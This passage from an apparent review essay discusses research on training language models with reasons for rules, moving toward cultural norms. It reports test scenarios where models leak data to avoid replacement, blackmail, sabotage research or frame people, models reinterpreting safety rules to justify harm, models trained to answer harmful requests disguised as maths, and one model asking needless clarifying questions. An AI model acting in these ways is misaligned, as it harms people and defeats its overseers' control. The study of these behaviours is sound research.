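To check whether the documents alone accounted for the values, Li and colleagues also tested models that had trained on the documents and on ordinary assistant conversations, but not on the cheese preferences. These models showed the values less strongly. Training on conversations about cream cheese had apparently strengthened a model's preference for cheap transport, which is hard to explain unless the model had connected the cheeses with affordability. This is about the clearest evidence that a reason can change what a model learns from the same examples, although it comes from one small model and a toy problem.

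The researchers made up both explanations in the experiment, and each model generalised from the one it got. A model trained on an outsider's theory of a custom would presumably do the same. A false reason could therefore do more harm than no reason, because the mistakes would spread to cases the examples never covered.

### Rules, reasons and more rules

Li and colleagues then tested more serious behaviour. In their main test, a model working as a company's email agent discovers that the company may replace it. It can prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking confidential data. The test differed a good deal from the fine-tuning conversations, which were single exchanges with a user.

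To find out what a spec should contain, the researchers wrote three versions with the same five core rules. One stated only the rules. Another also explained the values and motives behind each rule. The third split each rule into many subrules and was as long as the version with explanations. The amount of training data was the same for all three.

Both longer versions reduced harmful behaviour compared with the bare rules, so more detailed rules helped too. The explanations had a clearer advantage over subrules in preventing what the researchers call policy misuse, where a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify doing harm. The table shows how often this happened:

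| Version of the spec | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

Since the two longer versions were equally long, length can't explain the difference between them. The reasons may have clarified what each rule covers, or they may have made the model more inclined to follow the rules. The first effect matters more for cultural norms. A chatbot advising a host in Chengdu on whether to open a present has no motive to break the norm, but it must identify which cases the norm covers.

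The advantage of training on a spec can also shrink. In a separate comparison, the researchers kept the documents the same and raised the number of fine-tuning examples from 1,250 to 80,000. Models trained on the documents did better at every size, and needed 10 to 60 times fewer examples to get similar results. But when the examples included written reasoning, Qwen3 almost caught up without the documents. Harmful behaviour was close to zero either way, so the test was too easy to show whether any difference remained. If the same holds for cultural norms, explanations would be most useful for communities that rarely appear in training text, where thousands of good examples are hard to find.

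*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) found much less benefit from reasons. The researchers trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on three constitutions with the same five rules. The first gave no reason for the rules, the second said only that the constitution assigned them, and the third derived four of them from the fifth rule, which was to favour America. When the researchers asked the models to explain their choices, the second model cited its constitution and the third cited benefits to America, so both could give the reasons they had been taught.

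The researchers then rewarded the models for breaking the rules, for instance by answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. All three learned to do so at similar rates and differed little on other tests of honesty and harmful behaviour.

This doesn't directly contradict Li and colleagues, who didn't go on to reward their models for misbehaving. The reasons were also of a different kind. The third constitution's reason for forbidding help with serious harm is that America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI. That is a poor guide to what counts as serious harm, whereas a reason about the people who would get hurt would at least point to the right considerations. Still, the result makes it doubtful that a model will keep following a rule just because it can explain it.

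### Good conduct with and without the reasons

The best-known evidence for teaching reasons comes from Anthropic. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) started from Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model. When fictional test scenarios gave it the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime, it did so 22 per cent of the time on average.

The researchers first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation. Misconduct fell only to 15 per cent, even though the training scenarios were similar to those in the test. They then generated new transcripts with extra instructions telling the assistant to think carefully about its role, be open and respect established rules, and removed these instructions before training. The assistant behaved correctly in both sets, but in the new one it more often explained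 the ethical stakes instead of just doing its task. Training on the new transcripts reduced misconduct to about 3 per cent, and to about 1 per cent with nearly three times as much data.

The comparison is persuasive because the assistant behaved correctly in both cases, but it doesn't completely isolate the effect of the reasons. The extra instructions could also have changed the assistant's tone, caution or willingness to leave decisions to people, and a model could learn any of these from the transcripts. A stricter test would keep the new transcripts but cut the sentences that give reasons.

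Another drawback of training on scenarios like those in the test is that the model may improve only on them. Kutasov and colleagues therefore built conversations in which the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight. A model trained on 3 million tokens (pieces of text) of these conversations did as well on the tests as one trained on 85 million tokens of the scenarios, and it did better on a broader assessment of misbehaviour.

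The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Claude drafted a dilemma and improved it, then wrote an answer under instructions to follow Anthropic's constitution. It was then given the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer. Leaving out the improvement of the dilemmas made almost no difference. Without the final rewriting, misconduct was 19 per cent, which the researchers put at 19 times the rate with it. The unrevised answers probably also gave reasons of some kind, since the model that wrote them had been told to follow the constitution. It seems that the reasons in the training data have to be good ones.

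This seems to conflict with the view of Leibo and colleagues that repetition changes implicit norms regardless of whether the arguments are sound. But their claim is about people, and the rewriting may have improved other things besides the arguments.

### Reciting a principle and acting on it

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution itself. They worried that a model might memorise the constitution's principles without acting on them, so they compared models trained on different amounts and mixtures of these documents. Models that recalled the constitution better also gave better answers to open-ended questions and resorted to blackmail less often. The researchers conclude that the models had internalised the content to some extent.

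The correlation is encouraging, but it would also appear if more training improved recall and conduct separately. Their finding that the models answered differently about what Claude believes and what they themselves believe gives more cause for doubt. The gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5, a later model whose training used these methods. A model may be able to describe Claude's beliefs without holding them, as an anthropologist can describe what villagers believe about their ancestors without believing it.

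In *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, a Google DeepMind team trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents that described its intended character and on conversations that displayed it. The early models could list the traits before they reliably showed them in conversation, so anyone who tested only whether they could list them would have wrongly concluded that the training had worked.

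To teach the model to take sensible initiative, the team wrote conversations in which it asked for clarification when a request was vague. Every example was reasonable, but the model began asking for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" The team suspects that a dataset full of "if X, then Y" examples can teach a model to do Y whether or not X is true. Their most successful document explained how to weigh the traits against each other and when not to follow them, but they didn't test whether this was why it worked.

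OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a negative result in March 2026. Researchers trained a model similar to o4-mini, a 2025 reasoning model, on 230,000 documents about fictional AIs that behaved well. The documents explained why the AI had rejected the alternative. This training improved the model's answers to multiple-choice questions about similar situations. On more realistic tests, the model did no better overall than one trained on documents about AIs behaving badly.

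The results may differ because OpenAI's researchers deliberately left out later training in good conduct, so their model had the stories but no examples of its own to connect them with. Li and colleagues found that documents and examples worked far better together than either alone. Reasons may therefore help mainly by showing a model how to generalize from its examples, as with the cheeses, and do little without examples.

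### From company rules to cultural norms

All these experiments concern toy preferences or developers' rules for how an AI should behave. None taught a model why people in a community follow a norm and then tested it on the exceptions that community makes. Any claim that the results carry over to cultural norms is therefore an inference.

The inference is reasonable for norms with a clear purpose, such as taking off one's shoes to keep a floor clean. Nunes and colleagues found that models already use such a purpose when the prompt states it, so they could probably also learn from it in training. The inference is weaker for most other norms. A company that writes a rule knows why it did so and can put the reason in the spec, but nobody wrote the norm about presents, so there is no author to ask. Arbitrary norms, such as greetings, may have no deeper reason to teach.

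Wang, Zhu and Sang (2025), in *Reasoning Shapes Alignment*, come closer to training on reasons for cultural views. They used questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about subjects such as religion and family. For 18 countries, they had a model summarise some of the results as cultural norms, then write reasoning that led from these norms to the country's most common answers. They fine-tuned the model on this reasoning and tested it on other questions from the survey. A score of 100 would mean matching the majority's answer every time:

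| 14-billion-parameter model | Score |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 65.55 |
| Fine-tuned on answers only | 65.99 |
| Fine-tuned on reasoning without the norms | 66.20 |
| Fine-tuned on reasoning with the norms | 66.73 |
| The same, with further training on right and wrong answers | 66.90 |
| Norms in the prompt, no training | 68.24 |

Adding the norms to fine-tuning on reasoning improved results by at most 0.7 points, and putting them in the prompt worked better. This is weak support for teaching reasons, but it is also a weak test. Many of the "norms" only restate survey results, such as that most Americans believe in life after death, without explaining them. The researchers also had the model generate reasoning repeatedly until it reached the known answer, so they selected reasons to fit the answer, much as Haidt thinks people find reasons to fit their verdicts. When asked whether Americans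 would mind having drug addicts as neighbours, the trained model cited American norms of health, safety and community well-being. An American might recognise that explanation, but nobody checked whether the survey respondents would have given it.

### Supplying the norm from outside

A developer could also leave the model unchanged and use a second model to supply the norms that apply. *NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, November 2026) trains one model, the generator, to write out the norms that bear on a situation. An unchanged model, the responder, then answers the user with those norms in its prompt. When a traveller asks for advice about sunscreen, for example, the generator can add what people in that place expect visitors to wear.

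The training examples show why a norm is more than a pattern of behaviour. For many of the norms, the researchers wrote one scene in which nobody has acted, one in which someone follows the norm and one in which someone breaks it. The generator has to state the same norm for all three, so it can't just describe what the person did.

They tested the system on 483 questions that involve a norm, and measured how many answers mentioned it (coverage) and what share of an answer's claims about norms matched the reference on average (faithfulness). The responder was a small Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, and the generator had 9 billion:

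| System | Coverage | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Responder alone | 52.4% | 31.7% |
| Responder fine-tuned on good answers | 58.8% | 39.1% |
| With an untrained generator | 72.7% | 43.4% |
| With the trained generator | 76.8% | 53.2% |

Consulting a second model, even an untrained one, produced most of the 24-point gain in coverage. Training that model, the generator, added only 4 of those points, though it accounted for nearly half of the gain in faithfulness. The untrained generator was larger than the responder, and it was also told that the user's question involved a broken norm. Much of the benefit may come from being told to look for a norm, as it did for the newcomers who met with silence in the experiments by Wynn and colleagues.

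A language model produced these scores. When two people graded answers to 50 of the questions, the trained generator did no better than an untrained one with three examples in its prompt. Coverage was 73 per cent for the trained generator and 75 per cent for the untrained one, a difference well within the margin of error.

Only 240 of this system's 1,290 training examples include the reason for the norm, always taken from the source text so that the generator wouldn't learn to invent one. Zhang and colleagues didn't train a version without those reasons, so their results can't show whether the reasons helped. Their tests also give credit for mentioning the right norm, which a model can do without knowing why anyone cares about it. Arif and colleagues had found that stating a norm in the prompt improved advice more than stating the value behind it.

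Supplying the norm may be enough for ordinary cases, and it lets users see the norm and dispute it. For an unforeseen exception such as the ice-cream cake, the responder would probably also need the reason for the norm, and that reason would have to be one the hosts would recognise.
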